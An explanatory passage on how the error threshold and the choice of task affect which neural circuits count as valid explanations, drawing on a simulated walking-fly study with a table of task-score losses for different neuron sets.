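The number of acceptable explanations also depends on how much error researchers allow. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, studied a simulation of a walking fly in which an earlier team had found that 148 neurons were enough to produce the rhythm. They measured how much the task score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell when only a given set of neurons remained:

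| Neurons kept | Average loss in task score |
|---|---|
| The published 148 | 0.017 |
| The same set without neuron 1167 | 0.912 |
| Neuron 86 in place of neuron 1167 | 0.078 |
| The published set plus neuron 86 | 0.0004 |

With a maximum loss of 0.05, the circuit that replaces neuron 1167 with neuron 86 fails, and the published circuit was the only one of its size that passed. With a maximum of 0.10, the substitute passes too. Whether neuron 1167 counts as essential therefore depends on the chosen limit, even though the simulated fly is the same. The search was not exhaustive, so other circuits of that size might also pass at 0.05.

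The choice of task had a similar effect. When Mahdavi and colleagues changed only the task, the best circuits they found had 155 and 149 neurons. Apart from the input and output neurons that every circuit had to include, the two circuits contained 11 distinct neurons in total and shared only three of them. When researchers find two circuits in one network, they therefore have to check that both do the same task and meet the same limit on error before concluding that either is wrong or that the network has two independent ways of doing one thing.
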